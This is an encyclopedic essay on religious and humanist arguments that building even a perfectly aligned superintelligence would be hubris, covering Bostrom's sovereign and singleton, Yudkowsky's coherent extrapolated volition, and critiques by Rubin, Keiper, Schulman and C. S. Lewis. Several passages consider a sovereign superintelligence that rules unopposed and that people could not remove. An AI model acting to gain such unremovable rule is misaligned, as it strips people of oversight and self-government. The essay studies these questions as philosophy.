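# Religious and humanist critiques of aligned superintelligence as hubris

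## What an aligned superintelligence would be, and what the charge of hubris says

A superintelligence is an artificial mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Leading AI companies have made building one their stated goal, according to an Asia Times article by a signatory of an October 2025 appeal to stop such research. Many people who fear the result hope to give the machine human values so that it would serve people instead of harming them. Work towards that goal is called alignment. A smaller group of religious and secular writers object to the hope itself, because they believe that making such a being would be hubris, or overreaching pride, even if the alignment worked perfectly.

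Their objection applies even if alignment succeeds, though it is easy to confuse with the more common warning that alignment will fail. Almost everyone would agree that a machine that kills everyone is a bad outcome, but it is much less obvious what could be wrong with one that cures diseases, keeps the peace and never turns on its makers.

### The machine and its possible roles

The definition above comes almost unchanged from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Quillette (2024) credits with moving worries about AI safety from "silly" to "serious". *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets the threshold at a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually every task. The paper gives the example of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.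 A superintelligence would reliably outperform them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, does not qualify because it does nothing else.

The same researchers add that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, since physics and the theory of computation limit any intelligent system. Since the machine could not have a god's attributes, a critic who calls it a god must mean the role it would fill.

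Alignment is a looser term. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives a common definition, which is making sure that an AI's goals, values and behaviour match what its creators or operators intend. In practice most researchers work only on behaviour, because nobody can yet say what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the worry back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. It also borrows the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of things an AI might align with: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A chatbot that formats a letter as asked has followed an instruction, but a machine aligned with human values would need some view of how people ought to live.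 Critics mostly have the values end of the list in mind. An older name for a machine aligned with human values, in use from about 2001, is Friendly AI.

How much a superintelligence would decide for itself depends on its design. Bostrom distinguished three types, which *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises:

- An oracle only answers questions. Bostrom's own everyday example is the pocket calculator.
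- A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A participant in the reading group suggested industrial robots.
- A sovereign acts in the world on its own judgment, in pursuit of aims that may be long-range. The same participant suggested self-driving cars.

Even an AI that did an office job without waiting for orders would count as a "sovereign". The boundaries between the types are also blurry. Quillette classes ChatGPT as an oracle and the custom versions that can take actions as genies, and with enough ability, an AI of any type could imitate the others.

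*Superintelligence 15* notes that the better an AI's goals match ours, the less people need to watch over it. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives reasons why a genie might be easier to make safe than a sovereign, but these reasons concern the risk of failure, and most no longer apply once alignment has succeeded. The sovereign is therefore the natural test case for the charge of hubris. The best-known design for one is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if we knew more and thought better, where those wishes agree.

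A sovereign with no rivals would be a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can block any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. A national government comes close to this inside its borders, but it has foreign rivals. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligence that nobody could thwart. Bostrom thinks a good one could end arms races and solve other problems that divided powers cannot. But if it turned bad, people would have no neighbouring state to flee to, copy or call on for help, and the singleton might last for ever. He also imagines a superintelligent singleton that enforces a few background conditions and otherwise goes almost unnoticed, so that people could live much as they pleased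 but could not remove it.

Not every developer wants this. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) says the Microsoft team he leads is trying to build a "subordinate, controllable AI", mostly specialised by field and with real limits on its autonomy. In Bostrom's terms, such systems would be oracles and genies.

### The argument

Stripped of its imagery, the charge runs like this:

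1. Suppose alignment succeeds. A superintelligence exists, it acts as its makers hoped, and it goes on doing so.
2. Making such a being, or living under its rule, would still be wrong.
3. People who work to bring about something wrong share in the fault.
4. So alignment work that aims at such a being shares the fault.

Suleyman points out that people would have to contain and align a self-improving system constantly, "in perpetuity", so the critic concedes a lot in step 1 by granting that the system is aligned and will stay that way.

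Step 2 contains two separate claims. An objection to *making* the being applies even to a confined oracle, or to a machine that shuts itself down an hour after it starts. An objection to its *rule* mostly doesn't apply to the oracle, but it would apply equally to a benevolent superintelligence that humans hadn't made, such as one from another star. Critics often move between the two objections, and a reply to one may not answer the other.

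One reply is that the critic has described one more failure of alignment. If human values include a wish not to live under a machine's rule, then a machine that rules does not fit human values. This seems right if the target of alignment is values and not just instructions. But it does little to answer the objection to making such a machine at all, because if the act of creation is wrong, the wrong is done before the machine does anything.

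Steps 3 and 4 depend on the word "aims". Someone who expects superintelligence to come anyway, and works to make it less dangerous, is not obviously aiming at it.

### Three things "hubris" can mean

Writers who use the word "hubris" often mean several things at once. Joanna Ng, an inventor who headed research at IBM Canada, asks in Christianity Today's *How Artificial Super-Intelligence Is Today’s Tower of Babel* (2020) whether achieving superintelligence is hubris. She writes that its builders, like those of the tower in Genesis, want human supremacy, glory for themselves and independence from God. She also doubts that anyone can achieve it, and wonders whether it is another human project "waiting to fail". A mistake about what is possible, a bad motive and a breach of God's order are different faults, and if the project succeeded, that would disprove the first charge but not necessarily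 the other two.

Hubris as error means overrating one's competence, which can be judged by ordinary evidence such as track records, forecasts and tests. Ng's version of the charge has held up poorly. She wrote that AI could solve only narrow problems, but Genewein and colleagues cite AI systems that have since constructed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and moved a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. These achievements don't answer the charge of overconfidence about *safety*. Suleyman writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how to guarantee it.

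All of this concerns the odds, which step 1 sets aside, so error is mostly no longer an issue. But a person who stakes the world on a coin toss and wins was still reckless. Success might even make things worse. Aristotle thought that people who prosper by accident come to credit their own ability, believe that nothing can harm them and grow contemptuous of others. The fault is in the gamble, though, so builders who waited until they had good grounds for confidence would not be guilty of it.

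Hubris as vice is a wrong attitude, such as the wish for total mastery. The attitude can be wrong even if the project succeeds, since a person can get exactly what they want and be wrong to have wanted it. The philosopher Michael Sandel similarly criticises parents who design their children and lose the sense of life as a gift. One test for the vice is to imagine offering the builders the same cures and peace by slower, ordinary means. Anyone who would still prefer the machine wants something besides the benefits. Resentment of every outside limit would also suggest the vice, while a willingness to stop when asked would be evidence against it.

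Suleyman denies the bad motive. He writes that his team is not climbing "a mountain for its own sake", and he points to medicine and clean energy. That is some evidence, though weak, because it comes from a company post that ends by recruiting engineers. The larger difficulty for the critic is that a vice belongs to people. If only some builders have it, the complaint applies to them and not to the project. To condemn the project, the critic has to show that nobody could want an aligned superintelligence without having the vice, which is a much stronger claim.

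Hubris as trespass means taking a role that does not belong to human beings, such as God's. This charge also applies to an aligned superintelligence, because good results have no bearing on whether the role was ours to take. Ng's version depends on rank. God stands above humanity, and Genesis gives humanity a mandate to subdue the earth, in which she includes AI. She recommends building machines that serve people, which stay in their place in this order, unlike machines meant to supersede people.

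To support a charge of trespass, a critic has to explain who assigned the role, to whom, and why this particular machine intrudes on it. Opponents of the charge can deny that anyone assigned the role, or argue that people already rightly hold such roles, since parents shape their children's minds and legislators make laws that bind people not yet born. A secular critic cannot appeal to God as the owner of the role and has to name somebody else, perhaps each generation or each person.

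### Greek hybris, and why Prometheus

The Greek word *hybris* had a more specific meaning than "hubris" does today. In many Greek states it named a serious crime, usually one of violence or sexual abuse, as the classicist Nick Fisher explains in *Hybris in Ancient Greece* (2025). Scholars once took it to mean arrogance that offends the gods by exceeding mortal limits, which is close to the modern sense. Fisher reinterpreted it as a matter of honour. Aristotle, his main authority, defined it as doing or saying things that shame a victim, only for the pleasure of feeling superior.

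Cairns (1996), in *Hybris, Dishonour, and Thinking Big*, thought that Fisher had made too much of the insulting act and too little of the attitude behind it. On his view, people who put themselves first and forget that they are "one among others" slight those others even when they single out no victim. Hybris against the gods fits the same pattern, and Plato thought it the worst kind because the gods stood at the top of the scale of honour. Fisher has since conceded part of the point about attitude, but still maintains that ambition alone, or "thinking big", was not hybris.

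A laboratory that builds a superintelligence to cure disease is not guilty of hubris by Aristotle's definition, because it wants a result and means no insult. It might be guilty by Cairns's wider account if its staff had come to treat everyone else's claims as beneath notice. On either account, anyone who makes the charge in the Greek sense has to say whose honour suffers, which the modern sense does not require.

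A charge of hubris can protect something valuable, but it can also protect only the people who set the limit. Greek elites charged their social inferiors with *hybris* for failing to stay in their place, according to Mirko Canevaro's work, which the Bryn Mawr Classical Review's *Hubris, ancient and modern* (2026) describes.

Prometheus, the god who stole fire for humankind, became the emblem of hubris. In Herbert Weir Smyth's 1922 translation of Aeschylus's *Prometheus Bound*, Zeus's servant Power taunts him for his "insolence" in "wresting from the gods their honors" to give them to mortals. The messenger Hermes later repeats the accusation in nearly the same terms. The offence is therefore hubris in the Greek sense, a theft of honour. Power also mocks Prometheus for lacking the foresight to escape his chains, but the fire worked, and mortals learned every art from it. Because his project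 succeeded, Prometheus fits the charge against aligned superintelligence better than Icarus, whose wings failed.

In another version of the myth, as Romantic Circles' *Modern Prometheus* explains, Prometheus made human beings out of clay and brought them to life with the stolen fire. Mary Shelley combined the maker and the thief in *Frankenstein*, whose subtitle is *The Modern Prometheus*. Writers have since used her book to condemn new inventions, from atomic energy to genetically modified food, as Engelsberg Ideas' *Victor Frankenstein’s bad habits* notes. Because the image has been used against so many inventions, anyone who uses it against superintelligence needs a further reason why it applies. Not everyone blames Prometheus, either. Shelley's father, William Godwin, stressed that Prometheus had freed humanity from dependence on the gods, and independence from God is one of the things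 Ng holds against the builders of superintelligence.

### Who makes the charge, and on whose behalf

Religious writers say that the project wrongs God, or the order God gave to creation. Secular humanists say that it wrongs human beings by harming their freedom or their practice of moral judgment, or that it wrongs later generations, who would inherit values they had no part in choosing. Posthumanists, who deny that humanity holds a privileged place among minds, see the hubris in the alignment. They think it may wrong the machine, or other possible minds, which humans propose to shape to their liking.

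These positions contradict one another and recommend different things. Suleyman says he wants to keep humanity "at the top of the food chain". Ng, who wants AI to submit to humankind, could accept much of that. A posthumanist would see it as close to an admission of hubris.

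## Coherent extrapolated volition and its first humanist critics

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to plan a superintelligence without giving its programmers the last word on how people should live. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied Friendly AI, and assumed that the programmers of the first superintelligence would have "no special moral privileges". He wrote that he had never thought he had the wisdom or authority to lay down Ten Commandments for an AI or for humanity, so he proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a way to refer the question back to everyone. The humanist critics of 2011 attacked an older version of Friendly AI, but some of their objections also apply to CEV.

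### Wishes and volitions

The paper begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has followed his instruction without helping him. What Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was is his *volition*. To extrapolate it means to work out, from a model of his mind, what he would want under better conditions. CEV uses four:

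- *If we knew more.* Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- *If we thought faster.* Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks thinks for another week and finds a simpler way.
- *If we were more the people we wished we were.* Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. His volition does not include the murder.
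- *If we had grown up farther together.* The model covers how people would influence one another, and not just what each would conclude alone in a padded cell.

In the case of Steve, the machine favors one part of Fred over another. Yudkowsky would not let people do this to each other. He wrote that if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, people should accept the friend's decision, because humans guess badly and are too fond of meddling in other people's lives for their own good. He thought a machine needed different precautions, and that giving Fred a genie that warned him about a fatal wish and then granted it would be hardly better than shooting him.

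The paper also gives three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction: the same person would refuse the banana if offered it and complain if he wasn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. Fred would agree about the diamond at once, so the distance is short, whereas at a long distance he would find his extrapolated volition incomprehensible.

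### Which wishes the AI acts on

Coherence is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. The AI would act only where wishes cohere, and it would need more agreement to steer people towards something than to stop something. In Yudkowsky's example, our unimaginably distant future selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons we can't follow. He thought this was a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but a decent reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

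He gave no formula for weighing wishes, but a made-up one shows how the parts fit together. In an imaginary village of 100 people, the weight of each side of a question is the number of people on it, times the strength of their wish (1 to 10), times its clarity (from 0 for completely muddled to 1 for completely clear).

| Question | Wishes today | Extrapolated wishes | What the AI does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
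| Keep drinking from the old well? | 80 yes, 20 indifferent | 97 no, 3 unpredictable | Closes or cleans the well |
| Expel the ten newcomers? | 60 yes, 40 no | 60 weakly yes but muddled, 30 indifferent, 10 strongly no | Gives no help, and may protect the newcomers |
| Stay a farming village or become a trading town? | 70 farm, 30 trade | 35 farm, 30 trade, 35 unpredictable | Leaves the choice open |

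If arsenic has seeped into the well and nobody knows, the AI acts against what 80 people want today, because almost everyone would stop drinking from it if they knew. The distance between what they want now and what they would want if informed is short, since they would agree as soon as they heard the reason.

The 60 villagers who want the newcomers gone would also like to be people who don't turn out their neighbours. Their wish has strength 1 and clarity 0.5, so it weighs 60 × 1 × 0.5 = 30. The 10 newcomers' wish to stay has strength 9 and clarity 1, so it weighs 10 × 9 × 1 = 90. Yudkowsky's own illustration similarly compares a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity with a strong, clear one held by 10%. On the third question, 35 villagers have yet to make the decisions that will shape what they want, so there is no coherent wish to act on.

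But if the 60 had a settled wish of strength 5, their side would weigh 300 and the newcomers would lose. CEV does not rule this out. Yudkowsky called it "a real possibility" that 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. Christian Rovner, a correspondent whose questions the paper prints, was uneasy about leaving such things to a vote. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn what counts as an inalienable right only from people who see it as one. In his view, a programmer who wrote in his own bill of rights would be taking over the world. Yudkowsky also expected that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

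### A starting point with an off switch

Yudkowsky described CEV as an *initial dynamic*, a process for working out what people want to replace it with, rather than a permanent government. The replacement might be another superintelligence, a legislative procedure, a constitution or even a god. If people turned out not to want their extrapolated volitions carried out, the system would replace itself or shut down.

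He admitted that he had at first confused this with the question of whether CEV would be a "Nice Place to Live". For such a place, he imagined a few background rules that work like laws of nature, are simple enough for anyone to learn, and do not manage the details of individual lives.

Yudkowsky argued that granting each person their own volition could be a good outcome but would be a bad starting point. A collective process can decide to become an individual one, but separate individual volitions could not change the rules that govern them all, so the programmers' mistakes would be permanent. A baby's volition, extrapolated alone, also might not include growing into a human adult.

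Before the launch, one person, whom Yudkowsky called the Last Judge, might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He wasn't sure whether this check was necessary. Even a good future would horrify us in some way. Interracial marriage in the America of 2000 would have disgusted most abolitionists of 1800, and a judge like them might veto moral progress. Without a judge, though, a mistake in the design could go unnoticed.

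Yudkowsky's rule for the programmers was "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." They could halt the project but not correct its answers. They also couldn't keep redefining volition until they liked the result. He allowed them about three tries. Eventually they would have to start the AI irrevocably and give up the off switch too.

### Whether people stay in charge

Two of Yudkowsky's aims for CEV bear directly on hubris. It should avoid "hijacking the destiny of humankind" and keep humankind "ultimately in charge of its own destiny". He tested the design by asking what he would tell al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and honestly feared getting it wrong. He would tell them not to trust their present selves and to include everyone in the extrapolation, so he thought he should do the same. As people grew wiser, their decisions would come to match their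 volitions, and direct voting would take over. He saw it as an advantage that humanity would never hand its destiny to "an external god".

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a serious attempt to avoid trespass, but it does not fully succeed. The programmers still define what a volition is, and Yudkowsky conceded that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". CEV also follows what people would want if they knew more and thought better, rather than what they want now, so villagers could find their well closed even though none of them wanted it closed. If self-government means that people decide as they are now, CEV suspends it until their decisions are good enough.

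In a humanist objection printed in the paper, another correspondent, Samantha Atkins, wrote that the AI would be an alien "gift" to fix what humanity could not, and asked why humanity should not improve itself instead. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted a breathing space in which people could grow up, and elsewhere he compared CEV to "emergency first aid". He also said CEV had no moral authority, and that people who disagreed with it should go on making their own decisions so that someday they could grow up and vote. Whether that meets her objection depends on whether people would go on to improve themselves afterwards, which nobody could know in advance.

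### Bostrom's case for indirect normativity

Ten years later Bostrom made the general case for this kind of design, which he called *indirect normativity*. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of writing them down. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), a blog post on the book, lists it as one of four ways to give an AI safe motives. Another is direct specification, whose standard example is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being.

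According to a reader's notes on *Superintelligence* (2020), if a superintelligence gained a decisive advantage over everyone else, its values would shape humanity's future. But we may not know what we truly want or what is in our interest, so any list of values we wrote today would preserve our mistakes, perhaps permanently. A superintelligence would be better than we are at finding such mistakes, so on this argument we should give it a way to look for the right values and leave much of the thinking to it. CEV is Bostrom's main example of this approach. He also considered telling the AI to do whatever is morally right, which might demand more of people than they would accept.

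The argument for coherent extrapolated volition is an argument from humility. It assumes that we are not wise enough to choose a superintelligence's values, and critics who say that builders overrate themselves agree. Those critics could still answer that people who doubt their own wisdom could also choose not to build the machine.

*Superintelligence 23*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter, reports the mathematician Olle Häggström's worry that nobody could faithfully turn human values into anything coherent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal by Yudkowsky, replies that CEV needs people to agree only on some things. If people agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips but differ about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the former and leave the choice of toppings alone. This approach works less well when leaving things alone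 is itself one side's position, as it is on whether to help a dying man end his life.

### Rubin and the robots of *R.U.R.*

In *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (2011), an essay in the American journal The New Atlantis, Charles Rubin approached Friendly AI through Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in 1921 and introduced the word "robot". Its robots are living workers made in a factory, and they kill every human being but one. Rubin was more interested in the people who made the robots, most of whom meant well, than in the apparent failure of alignment.

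He found five ideas of a friendly robot in the play. The first is a robot that obeys without reward or complaint. The second frees humanity from work, the dream of Domin, the factory's director. The third makes a profit. The fourth lives with humans as an equal, as a visitor named Helena wants. In the fifth, two robots fall in love, and each offers to die for the other.

Women have stopped bearing children before the revolt reaches the factory. Alquist, the builder who will be the last man alive, blames a world in which nobody needs to do anything. Even without the revolt, humanity would have died out, only more slowly. Rubin saw a contradiction in Domin, who takes responsibility for remaking the human condition so that everyone else can be irresponsible. He wrote that a moral machine is "a safe slave". Owning slaves is bad for masters, and the better these slaves worked, the more people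 would depend on them and be subject to them. He thought the revolt only reveals a hierarchy that would have existed even if the design had worked perfectly.

A play is weak evidence about what idleness does to people. Rubin also mentioned falling birthrates in rich countries, but these have many possible causes, and he granted that the quest for moral machines need not end so badly. The comparison with slavery depends on whether the machine has a mind, because masters become contemptuous and tyrannical by commanding people, not by owning appliances. Rubin's point about dependence holds whether or not the machine has a mind.

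Rubin also asked how people would recognise a moral superior. Some of its better judgments would look wrong to us, he argued, and we couldn't tell whether the machine had failed or we had. Like children with an adult, we would have to take its goodness on faith. He found it ironic that materialists who refuse to trust God on those terms would trust a machine.

CEV partly addresses Rubin's difficulty, because an AI that followed it would require much stronger agreement before doing anything its beneficiaries could not understand. But Yudkowsky also guessed that a CEV would harm people by arguing with them or even showing its reasoning, since they should invent their own philosophies. People could then learn the rules they lived under but not the reasons for them, so much of the difficulty would remain after the launch.

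### The babysitter and the gunman

In *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence* (2011), Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman responded to Rubin in the same issue. They discussed a definition from Yudkowsky's 2001 book *Creating Friendly AI*, under which a friendly AI does what you ask, causes no involuntary pain, death, bodily alteration or violation of personal environment, and tries to stop such things when it sees them. They noted that this is close to Asimov's first two laws, which require robots to protect and obey people. They argued that we would have to "solve all of ethics" before we could guarantee that a machine would act ethically.

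Keiper and Schulman's first case is a robot babysitter. A child asks for ice cream. Nothing in the definition forbids it, but the robot knows that too much fat and sugar is unhealthy and that too little fat is also bad for children. The right response may depend on whether the child has eaten his dinner, is terribly sad, or has already started eating without permission. If the robot should stop him, it must also decide how much force it may use. Whether to let him climb a tree is a harder question, because risk may be vital to a child's development. Keiper and Schulman concluded that the robot would need to settle open questions in medicine, psychology, parenting and law before it could come close to guaranteeing the child's wellbeing.

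In their second case, a man holds a gun to someone's head and is squeezing the trigger, and an armed robot can stop him only by shooting. Either choice breaks the definition. The right choice also seems to change with each new fact, such as if the gunman is a police officer or the victim is a mad genius who claims to have a secret cure for cancer. They argued that better predictions would not be enough, because people disagree about how to value the outcomes, and that disagreement is the subject of moral inquiry. In their view, any moral being faces hard choices and conflicting motives.

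This is a fair criticism of the 2001 definition, and Yudkowsky had made much the same complaint in 2004. He wrote that human psychology has hundreds of drives, and that a list of ten principles would lose everything not on it. His example was Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots keep people from harm but disregard their liberty. Neither New Atlantis essay mentions CEV, though the proposal was by then seven years old.

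CEV was an attempt to avoid settling ethics first. Arbital compares it to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how to measure it. In the same way, people with opposed values might accept a common procedure, especially before they know its result.

Somebody must still settle some ethical questions first, however, including whose wishes count. CEV counts every living human equally. A commenter on the same page pointed out that others could argue for including every creature with wishes to extrapolate, the dead, or people not yet born, or for weighting people by their present influence. Yudkowsky defended the choice partly on practical grounds, saying that living humans are an easy group to agree on and that the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, can't complain about being left out. The entry also acknowledges that even a phrase like "know more" seems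 to contain value judgments. Keiper and Schulman were therefore right that nobody can bypass moral philosophy, but wrong to suppose that a designer must finish it.

The Foresight Institute's *Do we need Friendly AI?* similarly objected that Friendly AI was an attempt to redo moral philosophy "from scratch". Its alternative, which sounds much like CEV, was a "competent" AI that would understand what people want and act only in areas where it understood the effects.

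Current language models make the babysitter example look much less difficult. They learned from an enormous amount of human writing rather than from a four-part definition. When asked about the ice cream, they usually say to check what the parents said, ask about allergies, and allow a small bowl after dinner, much as a sensible sitter would. Like human sitters, they do this without settling any open question in medicine or child psychology.

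The models don't supply the guarantee that Keiper and Schulman were writing about. A model that usually gives sensible advice may not always act well, and recommending a small bowl is easier than deciding how firmly to hold a child who has grabbed the tub. The hard versions of the gunman case also remain, because a model trained on human judgments inherits human disagreements. Rubin had objected that a machine taught by people would be about as morally confused as they are and would have far more power.

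The gunman causes a particular problem for CEV because the AI is supposed to leave a matter open when people's wishes fail to cohere, but here doing nothing also harms someone. A sovereign AI might prevent the dilemma by arranging the world so that bullets no longer killed anyone. Hard choices are part of moral life, but that does not show that each of them is worth keeping. People already remove dilemmas when they can. A hospital that buys enough ventilators no longer has to choose which patients get one, and nobody thinks it should have kept the shortage for the sake of the doctors' characters.

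Most of these criticisms concern failure. Schulman, summarizing the exchange on a New Atlantis blog, calls a sentient, autonomous being that is guaranteed to be friendly "a technical impossibility". If that is right, builders who promise one show hubris in the sense of being mistaken about what they can build, but this objection would not apply to a machine that succeeded.

### Friends, rulers and slaves

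Two of Keiper and Schulman's arguments do concern success. They held that no machine could understand human longings unless it had some of its own, and wrote that "a being lacking longings very similar to our own cannot be our friend." They also borrowed the philosopher Hans Jonas's idea that only living things have needs and act on them.

That is probably true of friendship, since we want our friends to need us sometimes, but "Friendly" only meant that an AI was good for people. Yudkowsky said it would be more accurate to speak of a "Really Powerful Optimization Process", and he wanted something that would "shut up and help". An AI could help people without sharing their feelings, just as a doctor can treat a pain she has never felt. It is harder to say whether a machine could predict what people care about without caring itself. Yudkowsky planned for the AI to stop, visibly and harmlessly,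 if it found that it couldn't predict human moral judgments or that people did not want a machine without a soul to predict them.

Keiper and Schulman's other argument is that people want AI because they think they deserve riches and delights but are too terrible to achieve them reliably on their own. They wrote of AIs, "We want them because we want both rulers and slaves." The essay describes two possible futures. In one, machines do the work and everyone becomes an artist or a thinker. In the other, as in the film *WALL-E*, people become fat, idle and bored. Keiper and Schulman thought both futures distorted what humans are, creatures somewhere between beasts and gods who have to muddle along with virtue.

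This charge treats hubris as a vice, but they offered no evidence about what actual builders want. It fits one proposal they cited, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's 2011 suggestion that we might need an "AI Nanny", because a nanny is close to a ruler. It fits Yudkowsky's proposal less well, because he asked for neither obedience to every command nor a permanent guardian. Wanting help with something one could not manage alone, as a patient wants a surgeon, is also not much of a vice. The stronger part of the argument is about what happens to people who get all the help they want.

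### Too much help

Yudkowsky had worried about this too. Around the turn of 2009 he wrote a series of essays on what would make life worth living in a world without want, a subject he called Fun Theory. One of them, *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), discusses the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks, in which superintelligent Minds run a rich and mostly happy society. His main complaint was that the Minds replace the humans as the main characters. He saw the same problem in the Narnia stories, where the lion Aslan defeats the White Witch and the four children who are supposed to be the heroes merely accompany him.

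He preferred that people grow more intelligent at their own pace and then decide for themselves what other minds to create. Partly for that reason, he thought the first superintelligence should have no subjective experience if possible. In his view, creating a sentient one on his own authority would "amputate someone else's destiny".

*Free to Optimize* (2009) describes how help can harm the people who receive it. Very strong help can cut the link between your choices and what happens to you. Help that you merely believe to be reliable can take away the pressure to use your own strength. Some parents do this to their children with a large trust fund.

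The essay's main example concerns money. An AI aims to ensure that you have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. If it would have made up any shortfall, your effort made no difference to the total, because you would have had $1,000,000 even if you had earned nothing. Suppose instead that the AI gives everyone a flat $1,000,000 and then leaves. You earn your $999,750 and finish with $1,999,750. This AI gave you 4,000 times as much but controlled your life less, because each dollar you earned added to your total.

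A reader of the essay said more simply that what matters is what the AI would have done if you had worked less. By that measure, a benevolent machine could control your whole life without giving an order, and you might never notice.

*Free to Optimize* proposes a world with better rules and no "meddling gods" as the solution. It repeats the "Nice Place to Live" idea and adds an argument for it. People don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes, because they know that gravity has no exceptions. They learn how it works and build accordingly. An AI could improve the background conditions of life, keep them stable and simple, and let people make their own futures within them.

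The proposal has its own difficulty, because an AI that can foresee what everyone will do under each set of rules chooses the outcomes when it chooses the rules. To avoid this, it would have to choose the rules without looking too closely at how each person would respond to them. The essay seems to accept something like this, since it says a helper should respect people's wish not to have their lives optimised too hard, even when that wish concerns how the helper makes its decisions.

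Yudkowsky agreed with Keiper and Schulman, who wrote in The New Atlantis, that a life arranged by a kind machine could be a bad one, but they disagreed about why. Yudkowsky thought that living by your own strength matters because people want it, or would want it if they knew more, and that an AI with the right values would leave room for it. Keiper and Schulman thought that struggle and virtue are part of what humans are. If people's extrapolated preference were to let the AI look after them, coherent extrapolated volition would allow it, and a humanist would say that they had chosen badly.

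### Yudkowsky's second thoughts

In 2004 Yudkowsky warned that he might scrap CEV within a year. He kept it, but as a later goal. Arbital describes CEV as a goal to give a very advanced AI if you are extremely confident that you can align it with complicated goals. It recommends that the first such AI be limited to a particular task, with CEV as a possible goal for the second.

He also became less willing to trust the result. He worried that 90% of people, however wise they became, might still choose a world in which they could own and hurt artificial people. The later account lets those who contributed to the project vote yes or no on everyone's CEV, with votes weighted by contribution. If they vote no, the AI tries again without the parts of people's minds that would ignore others if they had unchecked power. If they vote no again, it shuts down. In 2004 he had written that anyone who tampered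 with CEV to make it come out right might as well abandon it. The vote may be a wise check, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

In 2023 he added a note to the page about an error Thomas Cederborg had found in one way of combining people's wishes. In that scheme, delegates for each person bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one person dictator. Suppose one villager in 100 sincerely wants to put everyone else in hell. Any of the other 99 would create a future worth +1 to each person, and hell is worth −100. The expected value of the lottery to an ordinary villager is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. The 99 would do better to give the one whatever he asked for in return for a promise not to build hell, so 1% of the population could take the whole future.

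Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot this, "potentially including Eliezer", was not smart enough to build CEV. He added that it "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing", even with a long time to think. By baseline humans he meant people with present-day human intelligence. He comes close to admitting hubris as error, but he concedes nothing to critics who think the project would be wrong even for people clever enough to carry it out.

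## C. S. Lewis's conditioners and the power to fix later generations' values

CEV consults only the people alive when the machine starts, though everyone born afterwards would live with the result. The literary scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis (1944) objected to this kind of power over people not yet born in *The Abolition of Man*. The planners he called "conditioners" used eugenics and propaganda, but his argument applies readily to programmers who choose a superintelligence's values. The objection holds even if the conditioners succeed, since Lewis allowed that the people they made might be perfectly happy.

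### The argument of *The Abolition of Man*

Lewis began with a school textbook that taught that a tourist who calls a waterfall sublime is only describing his own feelings. Lewis thought a waterfall could deserve to be called sublime. He borrowed the Chinese word *Tao*, "the Way", for the belief that some attitudes really fit the world and others don't, and he found this belief in Greek, Hindu, Jewish, Christian and Chinese traditions. For example, he did not enjoy the company of small children, and he considered this a defect in himself, like being tone deaf.

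People who discard the Tao usually want to keep some part of it, such as a duty to preserve the species. Lewis replied that facts alone never tell anyone what to do. "This will preserve society" leads to "do this" only if we ought to preserve society. Instinct doesn't help either, because instincts conflict, and we need something other than an instinct to choose between them. The only consistent alternative, he thought, was to give up on value altogether and turn human beings into whatever we like. His last lecture follows that alternative to its end:

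1. Power over nature is power that some people have over others. A man who pays for a flight has not become strong. The owners can refuse to carry him, and someone else can use an aeroplane to bomb him.
2. Some of this power reaches across time. Each generation shapes the next, and each resists the one before by changing what it inherited. If one generation learned to make its descendants exactly as it pleased, everyone after it would be weaker, however wonderful their machines, because it would have settled in advance how they used them.
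3. Within that generation, only a small minority would hold the power. Lewis pictured a few hundred people ruling "billions upon billions".
4. These conditioners would decide what sort of conscience later people have. Their own conscience could not guide the choice, because they would regard it as one more product that they could alter.
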